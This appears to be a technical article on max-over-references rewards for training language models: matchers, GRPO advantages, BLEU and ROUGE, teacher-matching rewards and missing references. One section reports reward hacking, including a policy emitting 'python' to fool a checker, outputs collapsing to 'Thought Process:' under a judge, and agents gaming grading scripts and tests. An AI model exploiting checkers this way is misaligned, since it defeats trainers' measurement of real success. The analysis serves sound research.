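# Max-over-references rewards in reinforcement learning: scoring against several valid answers, and how such rewards are gamed

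## Rewards, references and matchers

Many tasks used to train language models have more than one right answer. For example, a model asked to name the palace where Henry VIII was born can correctly answer "Greenwich Palace" or "Palace of Placentia", which are two names for the same place. The question comes from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it with both names as accepted answers. An agent can also complete a task through different actions. To turn on dark mode on a phone, it can go through the settings app or tap the tile in the quick-settings panel, and the phone ends up in the same state.

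Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. When a question has several valid answers, the scoring rule needs to give credit for any of them. One common rule, the max-over-references reward, compares the output with each answer in a list of acceptable answers and keeps the highest score.

### How a reward changes the model

The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. On the Henry VIII question, a policy might put probability 0.3 on "Greenwich Palace", 0.1 on "Palace of Placentia" and the remaining 0.6 on wrong palaces. Each output gets a numerical reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the average of these rewards weighted by the probabilities, here 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Training aims to raise the expected reward across all the questions in the training set. Dividing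 the combined 0.4 probability differently between the two correct names would not change the expected reward, although in practice training tends to concentrate it on one of them.

The usual tool is a policy gradient. The trainer samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters in proportion to

Ψ × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of output y given input x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Ψ is a score for how good y was. A positive Ψ makes y more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

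The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no output gets a negative score, so the update pushes up the probability of even a mediocre answer worth 0.4. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward that the policy can expect on that input, and call the result the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without biasing them. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own outputs is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline leaves it at zero.

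Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same question and uses their mean reward instead. The group-relative advantage of output i is

A(i) = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

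Suppose the policy answers the Henry VIII question four times, with "Greenwich Palace", "The Palace of Placentia", "Greenwich Palace in London" and "Hampton Court Palace". The reward is 1 if the output equals one of the two listed names, ignoring capitals and articles, and otherwise 0. That gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward sits 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two bare names more likely and the other two answers less likely, even though "Greenwich Palace in London" is correct. (Implementations differ in small ways. Wan and colleagues use n − 1 in place of n in the standard deviation, which would shrink these advantages to ±0.87.)

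If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the outputs in a group of G all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. It also proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the update scales with the group's standard deviation, so an evenly split group moves the policy most. Two popular variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

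### References and matchers

A reference is an answer or action that the task's builder lists as acceptable. The references for one input make up its reference set, which usually covers only some of the valid answers. These references are unrelated to the "reference model", a frozen copy of the model that many training recipes keep. A matcher is a function that scores how well an output agrees with one reference.

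Most matchers normalise both texts before comparing them. The reward in *GRASP* (2026), a method for training search agents, lowercases the text, removes "a", "an" and "the", strips punctuation and collapses extra spaces. If it kept "the", "The Palace of Placentia" would not match the listed name.

Exact match gives 1 if the output and reference are identical after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. "Greenwich Palace in London" scores 0 because it has four words and the reference has two. In *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the rule for a set of references gives a reward of 1 if the output equals at least one accepted answer.

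Containment match gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the output. The output "greenwich palace in london" contains the reference "greenwich palace", so the same answer now scores 1. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "cover exact match" and uses it to evaluate a search agent. Wang and colleagues apply a similar test to the documents an agent retrieves, and reward the agent if they contain an accepted answer.

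Token F1 is a graded matcher, meaning that it gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Song and colleagues use an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in output + words in reference)

"Greenwich Palace in London" shares two words with "Greenwich Palace", so it scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. "Hampton Court Palace" is the wrong building and shares only the word "palace", but it still scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.40.

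The table gives the reward of each answer under each matcher, taking the better of the two references, with the group-relative advantage in brackets.

| Output | Correct? | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwich Palace | yes | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.93) |
| The Palace of Placentia | yes | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.93) |
| Greenwich Palace in London | yes | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.67 (−0.40) |
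| Hampton Court Palace | no | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.73) | 0.40 (−1.46) |

Under token F1, "Greenwich Palace in London" gets two thirds of the full reward. Training still makes it less likely, because training reinforces only outputs that score above their group's mean, which is 0.77 here.

Exact match and token F1 were test metrics before they were training rewards. *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading-comprehension questions, used both, and scored each prediction by its best F1 over several human answers. It also scored people this way, treating one person's answer as the prediction and the other people's answers as the references. Humans got 86.8% on F1 but 77.0% on exact match, which rejected nearly a quarter of their answers. Most of the mismatches came from harmless extra words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where someone else had written "monsoon trough".

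### Missed matches, false matches and reward hacking

A missed match is a valid output that the reward rejects, and a false match is an invalid output that the reward accepts. Most papers call these "false negatives" and "false positives". With a graded matcher, either error can be partial. Wan and colleagues found that token F1 gave 0.67 to "June 3, 1943" when the correct date was June 2, 1943, and 0 to "Second" when the reference was "2".

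A checker's false-positive and false-negative rates have different denominators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as the probability that the checker accepts an output given that it is wrong, and the false-negative rate as the probability that it rejects an output given that it is right. If 20 of 100 outputs on a hard question are right, a false-negative rate of 10% loses 2 of those 20. A false-positive rate of only 5% lets through 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so 4 of the 22 rewarded outputs, or 18%, are wrong.

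A missed match penalises the policy for behaviour that deserves a reward, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out. The −1.00 for "Greenwich Palace in London" is a small example. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ties false matches more directly than missed ones to reward hacking, because they let a policy collect high reward without solving the task.

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not achieve what the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the race.

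Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions meets that condition only if one of the two is constant. No useful matcher can therefore be guaranteed unhackable over all policies, though a given training run may not find a policy that raises the matcher's score while lowering the true reward.

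Whether a policy learns to exploit a checker's errors depends a good deal on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but it has no way to trigger a random one. In their controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted outputs containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. False matches are therefore a much bigger problem when the policy can reproduce them at will than when they occur on a few odd outputs.

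### Why compare with references at all

The main reason is the number of outputs to score. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and drew on about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would produce over nine million outputs, more than any team of human markers could score inside a training loop. Comparing strings takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, and people only have to write the references once. Gupta and Joshi add that researchers have widely assumed such checks are hard to game, though much of their survey undermines that assumption.

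The available alternatives often depend on the task. For the dark-mode task, a script can check the phone's final state, so nobody has to list the possible routes. This requires a device or simulator that the builder can inspect and reset. The script also checks only what its author thought to include, so if it checks only the dark-mode setting, an agent that also deleted a contact would pass. Tool-using agents can game such grading scripts too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models.

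For code, a builder can run tests and reward any program that passes, however it is written. Tests therefore cope well with many valid solutions, but they tend to be too lenient. In another study in the same survey, an automated attacker that could retry found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

The remaining option is a judge model, a language model that grades the output as right or wrong. A judge can treat "Second" and "2" as the same answer. Wan and colleagues' search agent improved substantially when they replaced token F1 with a judge that was cheap to run as the training reward. They also evaluated the agent with a judge, a larger model from the same family that agreed with the training judge 97.62% of the time, so part of the gain could reflect biases the two judges share. A manual check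 of 100 evaluation verdicts found strong agreement, which makes it less likely that shared biases explain the whole gain.

Other results on judges are less encouraging. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In one training run, the judge tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs were eventually just "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found judge models more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but easier to hack during training, and recommends rules wherever they have both high precision and high recall.

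Judges probably do best on short factual answers, where they only have to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing. Even for these answers, the judge still relies on references. In the search-agent experiments, it received the accepted answer along with the output, so it replaced only the matcher.

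## Taking the best match, and how it differs from averaging or counting matches

If a question has three references, the matcher produces three scores, which the trainer has to turn into one reward. The max-over-references reward is the highest score. The trainer could instead average the scores, add them up, or compare the output with the pooled words of all three references. These rules can rank the same outputs differently, so the choice affects what the policy learns.

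### Definition and basic properties

Write y for the output, y_1, …, y_n for the references and m for the matcher. The max-over-references reward is

r(y) = max over i of m(y, y_i)

*A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) gives both exact match and token F1 as the maximum score over the reference answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives the maximum as the convention for questions with several answers.

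With a binary matcher, which gives only 0 or 1, taking the best match tests whether the output is among the accepted answers. Repeating or reordering the references does not change the score.

Adding a reference can never lower an output's score. If the new reference is y_{n+1}, the new score is the larger of r(y) and m(y, y_{n+1}), which is at least r(y). Adding a reference can also raise the score of a wrong output. On the Henry VIII question, "Palace of Versailles" has a token F1 of 0.40 against "Greenwich Palace". Adding the correct reference "Palace of Placentia" raises its score to 0.67, because the two names share "palace" and "of".

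An output's advantage can still fall when the list grows. With only "Greenwich Palace" on the list, exact match gives the four sampled answers to that question rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so "Greenwich Palace" has an advantage of +1.73. Adding "The Palace of Placentia" to the list gives that answer a reward of 1 too. Its advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.00, while the advantage of "Greenwich Palace" falls to +1.00.

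Scores against lists of different lengths are therefore also not comparable. *SQuAD* compares a model's answer with all n human answers to a question, but a person's answer with only the other n − 1, which gives the model a small advantage. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meeting transcripts, corrects for this by leaving out one reference at a time, scoring the model against the remaining n − 1, and averaging the n results. The correction can be large when the list is short. An output that matches one of two references exactly and shares no words with the other scores 1 against the full list, but (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 after the correction.

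### From translation scores to training rewards

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of several right answers early, because one sentence has many good translations. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU*, a score that compares a translation with several human ones. It counts the output's words that occur in any of the references and divides by the output's length in words, rather than looking for the best single reference.

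BLEU caps the count of each word at the highest number of times the word occurs in any one reference. An output of "the" repeated seven times scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", whereas it would score 7/7 without the cap. BLEU then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results, and applies a "brevity penalty" to outputs shorter than the references.

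Pooling suits translation because a good translation can share its opening with one reference and its ending with another. One of Papineni and colleagues' examples is an 18-word translation that begins "It is a guide to action which". The first six words open one reference, and "which" appears in another. Every word except "obeys" matches at least one of the three references, so the pooled word precision is 17/18, whereas only 12 of the 18 words match the closest single reference.

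More references usually raise a BLEU score as well. A human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. Unlike the maximum, BLEU can occasionally fall when references are added, because its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output. A ten-word translation with one eight-word reference gets no penalty. If an eleven-word reference is added, it becomes the closest, and the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 11/10), or about 0.90. The score then falls unless the new reference adds enough matching words.

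ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defines the score against several references as the highest of the scores against each one, with the same leave-one-out correction that *MeeQA* later used. According to the software's release notes, in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), versions before 1.5 averaged over the references instead. Version 1.5 added the best match as an option but kept the average as the default, so two ROUGE scores with the same name may come from different rules. Lin recommends the average for summaries, and the best match for translation and for questions that ask for a definition, where matching one reference is enough.

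Question answering benchmarks such as *SQuAD* typically take an answer's maximum score over the references. This test score needed little change to become a training reward. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) defined their reward as the maximum similarity between an output and any reference. They trained a small network to write single sentences without a prompt, so all 500,000 sentences in the training data counted as references. Comparing each output with all of them would have been far too slow, so they looked for a way to merge the references in advance.

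### One example under each rule

Suppose the question is who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and the references are "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", the author's pen name and real name. The policy produces three outputs:

- "Mark Twain", which is right.
- "Mark Clemens", which mixes the two names and is wrong.
- "Mark Twain Samuel Clemens", which lists both.

"Mark Twain" has a token F1 of 1 against the first reference and 0 against the second. "Mark Clemens" shares one word with each reference, so both scores are 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The list shares two words with each, so both scores are 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The table shows different ways of combining these scores, along with the number of references that the output contains in full and the pooled precision for single words.

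| Output | Best F1 | Mean F1 | References contained | Pooled word precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Twain | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark Clemens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mark Twain Samuel Clemens | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

Only best F1 ranks the plain correct answer first. Mean F1 scores it the same as the wrong name, because half of the average comes from a reference that a correct answer doesn't need to match. If these three outputs formed a GRPO group, "Mark Twain" would have an advantage of +1.34 under best F1. Under mean F1, it would have −0.71 and the list would have +1.41, so training would make the right answer less likely and the list more likely. Counting contained references also ranks the list first, and a policy can exploit that by naming many candidates.

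With exact match, the choice between maximum and mean often makes no difference to GRPO. An output can equal at most one of n different references, so the mean is the maximum divided by n, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of 1/n. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so averaging would give a question with ten references a tenth of the weight of a question with one.

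Pooled word precision gives every output full marks, so the group would produce no update. "Mark" occurs in one reference and "Clemens" in the other, and the calculation doesn't require both words to come from the same one. Let a(w, i) be the credit that word w earns against reference i. Scoring against the best single reference gives max over i of Σ_w a(w, i), while pooling gives Σ_w max over i of a(w, i). The pooled sum is always at least as large, and the two are equal only if one reference is the best match for every word.

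Schmidt and Hofmann treat the two expressions as equal for rewards that count words, arguing that each term depends on a single feature of the output. "Mark Clemens" is a counterexample, with a precision of 1/2 against its best reference and 2/2 against the pool. Their own reward compares words using BERT, a network whose vector for each word depends on the words around it. They accept that the two expressions are not equal for such vectors, but their faster version, which compares each word with up to 100 stored vectors for that word, still takes the maximum word by word. The vector for "Clemens" after "Mark" probably differs somewhat from the one after "Samuel", which would lower the mixed name's reward, but not necessarily by much.

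BLEU's longer sequences are a more direct safeguard. The pair "mark clemens" is in neither reference, so its two-word precision is 0, while the list scores 2/3 and "Mark Twain" scores 1. But a two-word name has no three- or four-word sequences, so full BLEU is a poor fit for short answers. Pooling works better when the parts of an answer can vary independently, as the clauses of a translation often can, than when they have to go together, as a first name and surname do.

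Mean F1 and BLEU also give a trainer no way to ask for several answers. If a question has two different answers, the trainer may want the policy to give both. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the AnsF1 reward for this case. The policy outputs a list of answers. Precision is the share of its answers that match a reference, recall is the share of references that it matches, and AnsF1 is their harmonic mean. With two references, giving one correct answer yields a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an AnsF1 of 0.67. Giving both raises AnsF1 to 1, and adding a wrong third answer lowers it to 0.8.

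AnsF1 depends heavily on whether two references are different answers or two names for the same answer. Zhang and colleagues merge equivalent answers into groups and keep the other wordings as aliases. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" form one group, a policy that gives either name has covered everything, and one that lists both as separate answers loses precision. Taking the maximum requires no such grouping, because further matches earn no credit. For the same reason, it cannot encourage a policy to give every answer to a question that has several.

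### The best reference and the best sample

The max-over-references reward compares a single output with a fixed list of references. It is easy to confuse with pass@k and max@k, which work on reinforcement learning often mentions and which take a maximum over several of the policy's own outputs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Max@k is the graded version, the expected highest reward among k samples.

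The policy from the Henry VIII example gives "Greenwich Palace" with probability 0.3 and "Palace of Placentia" with probability 0.1. If only "Greenwich Palace" is on the reference list, the policy's expected reward under exact match is 0.3. Adding the other name raises it to 0.4, because more outputs now count as right. Drawing two samples instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 0.4 to 0.64 without changing which outputs count as right. A trainer can do both by scoring each sample against the reference it matches best and then keeping the highest-scoring sample.

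Training for pass@k also puts more weight on questions that the policy rarely solves. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pass@k gradient multiplies the usual update for a correct output by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the policy's chance of getting the question right in one sample. For k = 10, this factor is about 6.3 when p is 5% and 0.02 when p is 50%. Rewarding the best of several samples can also favour a less reliable policy. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 6, and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but with two samples each, the second has the higher expected maximum, 7.5 against 6.

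Experiments show the same trade-off. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on mathematics problems. Training for eight samples instead of one lowered the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 22.2% to 20.7%, but raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts (pass@8) from 37.1% to 42.6%.

Maximising over samples also creates a credit-assignment problem. A simple implementation of max@k gives every output in a set of k the set's highest reward, so training reinforces a wrong answer that appears alongside a right one. RSPO calls this "hitchhiking" and avoids it by weighting each output separately. The problem does not arise when maximising over references, because they are fixed text that training does not update.

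With a binary reward, pass@k depends only on p, the total probability of accepted answers, just as the expected reward does. A policy that splits this probability between a palace's two names therefore scores no higher than one that puts it all on one name.

### ActionOPD: a reward between any-match and counting

*ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that lies between the maximum and a count. The method is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to act like a stronger "teacher". Both models are agents that call software tools and talk to users, for example to deal with a flight booking. At each step, the teacher proposes three actions, which serve as the references. The student proposes four, and the trainer scores each one against all three references. The student carries out its highest-scoring action but can learn from all four.

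The matcher compares what the actions do and ignores the reasoning before them. For tool calls, a program checks the tool's name and arguments, and a language model judges any remaining differences. For messages to the user, a language model checks whether the intent and the facts are the same. For example, "Basic-economy tickets cannot be changed" matches "Changes are not permitted for basic-economy tickets".

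The method starts from a pure count. Its ideal objective is the probability that the student's action agrees with an action drawn at random from the teacher. The matching reward for an action is the probability that the teacher would take it. If c of K teacher samples match the action, c/K is an unbiased estimate of that probability, but with three samples it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Yuan and colleagues therefore give the first match a full point and each further match a smaller bonus:

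- −1 if the output contains an invalid action
- 0 if the action is valid but c = 0
- 1 + λ(c − 1)/(K − 1) if c is at least 1

They set K = 3 and λ = 0.5, so one match earns 1, two earn 1.25 and three earn 1.5. If the teacher's actions are [A, A, B], the student earns 1.25 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for any other valid action.

This reward splits exactly into a counting part and an any-match part. Let α = λ/(K − 1), which is 0.25 here. For an action with at least one match, the reward is 1 + α(c − 1), which equals αc + (1 − α). For a valid action without a match it is 0. Both cases fit the formula

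r = αc + (1 − α) × [c > 0] − [invalid]

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the student's outputs gives the expected reward

J = αC + (1 − α)U − V

C is the expected number of matches, U is the probability of matching at least one reference, and V is the probability of an invalid action. U is the expected max-over-references reward with a binary matcher. In the [A, A, B] example, if the student does A with probability a and B with probability b, then C = 2a + b and U = a + b, so

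J = 0.25(2a + b) + 0.75(a + b) − V = 1.25a + b − V

Changing λ moves the reward between the two rules. At λ = 0, only U and the penalty remain, and A and B are worth the same. At λ = K − 1 = 2, only C and the penalty remain, and A is worth twice as much as B.

U does not measure how many of the teacher's actions the student can produce. A student that always does A has U = 1. Without the bonus, this policy is as good as any mixture of A and B, and with the bonus it is the best policy, with an expected reward of 1.25. The original objective also favors always doing A over copying the teacher's proportions. If the teacher does A 70% of the time and B 30%, a student that copies these proportions agrees with the teacher with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a student that always does A agrees with probability 0.7.

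Plain any-match also favors common actions when the references are samples, because a common action is more likely to be among them. With the same teacher and three independent samples, A is on the list with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and B with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Averaged over possible lists, the any-match reward for A is about 1.5 times that for B, compared with about 1.7 times with the bonus and 2.3 times with a raw count. A fixed list written by people does not have this sampling bias, although its writers may forget rare answers.

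The bonus also lets the trainer use some groups it would otherwise drop. If all four student actions match some reference, the any-match reward gives each of them 1, so all advantages are zero and the trainer drops the group. With the bonus, the rewards in such a group can differ. Suppose the student proposes A, A, A and B against [A, A, B]. B's reward is below the group mean of 1.1875, so training makes B less likely, even though it matches one of the teacher's actions. GRPO would divide by this group's small standard deviation, 0.108, and give B an advantage of −1.73, as large as if B had been wrong. Yuan and colleagues instead divide by a standard deviation shared across the whole batch, so that small differences in reward produce small advantages.

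To test the bonus, they trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher. The tasks came from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each version trained on 178 tasks for 50 steps, then made four attempts at each of 100 held-out tasks.

| Training reward | Success in a single trial | Success in all four trials |
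|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| Any valid action | 30.8% | 10.0% |
| Any-match, without the bonus | 36.9% | 14.2% |
| Any-match, with the bonus | 40.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding agreement with the teacher at all. The bonus added 3.1 percentage points to single-trial success and nothing to four-trial reliability. (This reliability measure requires every trial to succeed, so it is much stricter than pass@4, which requires only one.)

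The gain from the bonus is also small compared with the noise. The percentages are averages over the three domains and correspond to 160 successes in 400 trials with the bonus and 150 without it. Five of the ten extra successes were on airline tasks, five on shop tasks and none on telecom tasks. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the 2.5-point gain. The reliability scores are equal because the bonus version did better on airline tasks (15% against 10%) but worse on shop tasks (12.5% against 17.5%).

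Yuan and colleagues trained each version only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The reward also determines which of the four actions the student carries out, so removing the bonus changed the situations the student visited during training as well as the training signal. It also changed which groups dropped out for having equal rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence for rewarding agreement in meaning, but only weak evidence for adding a bonus for repeated matches.

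A larger experiment used different training tasks, two student sizes and two teachers. Training with the bonus raised the average score on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench, by 3.3 to 6.9 points over the untrained students. The experiment did not include a version without the bonus, so how much of the gain came from the bonus is unknown.

### When agreement among references is evidence of quality

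Rewarding an answer more for matching more references makes sense if agreement among the references is a sign that an answer is better, as it often is in summarisation. A summary has to leave out most of the text, and each writer decides separately what to keep, so a fact that four of five writers kept is probably important. Lin defends giving more weight to words that occur in more references by arguing that people normally prefer a summary closer to the consensus. Slides by Lin (2004) cite two earlier studies in support. One, with 25 human summaries for each of 50 utterances from Japanese television news, found that using several references made evaluation more stable if the metric took consensus into account. The other found that a stable consensus on content needed at least five summaries.

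"Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are equally correct names for the same author, but more people write "Mark Twain" because the pen name is better known. A reward that counts matches would reward the policy for choosing the more popular name.

When a teacher repeats an agent action across samples, the repetition can be evidence that the action is correct, or it can reflect only the teacher's habit. Suppose exactly one of five possible actions is correct, and the teacher picks it 60% of the time and each wrong action 10% of the time. If all five are equally likely to be correct beforehand, then after the samples [A, A, B], A has an 80% chance of being correct and B has a 13% chance. The second A is strong evidence for A, but the any-match reward scores A and B the same. Now suppose A and B both work, as with the two ways of turning on dark mode, and the teacher happens to use the settings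 app more often. The same [A, A, B] then shows only the teacher's habit. Because the samples are identical in both cases, a trainer has to know something about the task to tell which case applies.

The 80% also depends on the teacher's errors being independent across samples. Three samples from one model share its misconceptions. If the teacher misreads a company's refund policy, all three may contain the same mistake, and the bonus then gives that mistake the maximum reward of 1.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness and that the student can learn the teacher's errors.

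References from different sources help with this, though their quality seems to matter more than their number. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had several language models write reference answers to everyday instructions, then checked how often people preferred the response with the higher BLEU score in a pair. With five references, BLEU matched people's preferences in 74.2% of cases, close to the 76.7% of a trained reward model with eight billion parameters. One reference from a strong model was enough to reach over 72%, but one from a very small model gave only 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer response (65.1%).

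BLEU also worked as a GRPO reward. Training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the reward model. A version trained with five references did better than most versions trained with one. Answers in these tasks are long and open-ended, so wording shared with several good references is a plausible sign of quality. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where the same expression can take many forms.

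A trainer can also check each candidate answer against evidence, regardless of how often it appears. To find alternative answers for *A²Search*, Zhang and colleagues sampled about four million attempts at 49,938 questions from five search models. They kept only one copy of each identical answer to a question, so frequent answers had no advantage. Four other language models then voted on whether the documents found in each attempt supported its answer. This added alternatives for 19.0% of the questions. The method still relies on agreement, but the models vote on evidence they have read, and a wrong answer can fail the vote even if the search models gave it dozens of times.

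## What happens when valid answers are missing from the reference list

The max-over-references reward accepts every answer on the list, but people rarely list every valid answer. A strict matcher such as exact match scores the missing answers as wrong. This makes scores too low and, more seriously, changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a valid answer from the policy is accepted because it is in the reference set, so answers the policy gives often count for more than rare ones. The policy from the Henry VIII example gives "Greenwich Palace" with probability 0.3 and "Palace of Placentia" with probability 0.1. If only the first name is on the list, the list covers 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the policy's valid answers. A policy with the two probabilities swapped is right just as often, but the same list covers only 25% of its valid answers, so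 it receives a third as much reward.

In practice, a reference list covers the valid answers from some behaviours better than those from others, so a policy can raise its reward by moving towards answers that the list happens to cover, without being right any more often. If coverage were the same for every behaviour, missing references would multiply all expected rewards by the same constant and would not change which behaviour is best.

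### When leaving text alone pays

In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) worked out this effect for systems that correct learners' English. Suppose a system detects a possible error in a phrase. Let p_detect be the probability that the phrase is wrong, p_correct the probability that it is wrong and the system's correction is valid, and p_coverage the probability that a valid correction is among the references.

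If the system leaves the phrase alone, its output matches a reference only if the phrase was right all along, which has probability 1 − p_detect. If it makes the correction, the output matches only if the correction is both valid and listed. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays better when

p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

A system with p_detect = 0.8 and p_correct = 0.6 earns 0.2 on average by leaving the phrase alone. Correcting it earns 0.6 times the coverage, which is more than 0.2 only when coverage is above one third. At a coverage of 0.3, correcting earns 0.18, and at 0.5 it earns 0.30. With a complete list, it would earn 0.6, three times as much as leaving the phrase alone.

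The incentive comes from averaging over many phrases. The policy can't see whether the correction for a given phrase is on the list, so it learns what tends to be rewarded on phrases of that kind.

Scores that put more weight on precision make the problem worse. Grammar correction benchmarks mostly use F0.5, a version of F1 that counts precision more heavily than recall. Choshen and Abend model this by charging a penalty α for each correction that matches no reference, as a multiple of the reward for a match. Leaving the phrase alone then pays when

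p_correct × p_coverage − α × (1 − p_correct × p_coverage) < 1 − p_detect

With α = 0.5, correcting at 50% coverage earns 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the break-even coverage rises from 33% to 78%. With α = 1, the two options earn the same reward only if the list is complete. Such a penalty is meant to encourage some caution, but it also applies to valid corrections that the list omits.

The incentive also differs between kinds of error. A missing article has one or two possible fixes, so a short reference list probably includes them, but a badly chosen word can have dozens. For example, one learner wrote "This is especially to people who are overseas". One annotator changed this to "especially true for people" and the other to "especially relevant to people". None of the systems that Choshen and Abend examined supplied the missing adjective. Three changed "to" to "for", two made other small changes,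 and the rest left the sentence as it was.

The same pattern held across 15 systems from 2014 to 2016, which made fewer changes than the annotators, often by an order of magnitude. For example, an annotator changed exactly six words in 36 test sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences. The systems came closest to the human rate on spelling, plural endings and articles, and fell furthest behind on the choice of verbs, nouns and prepositions. This difference fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because word choice is also harder to correct. Punctuation was an exception, since it has few possible fixes but the systems still missed many errors.

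### How many references would be enough

The natural remedy is to collect more references. To find out how many it would take, Choshen and Abend asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words, then used a statistical method to estimate how many valid corrections the workers had missed. The estimated total averaged 1,351 valid corrections per sentence.

| Share of people who would write the correction | Corrections per sentence | Combined probability |
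|---|---|---|
| at least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| at least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| at least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

Some of the rare corrections may be mistakes, though when other annotators checked them, they accepted even the rarest 78% of the time.

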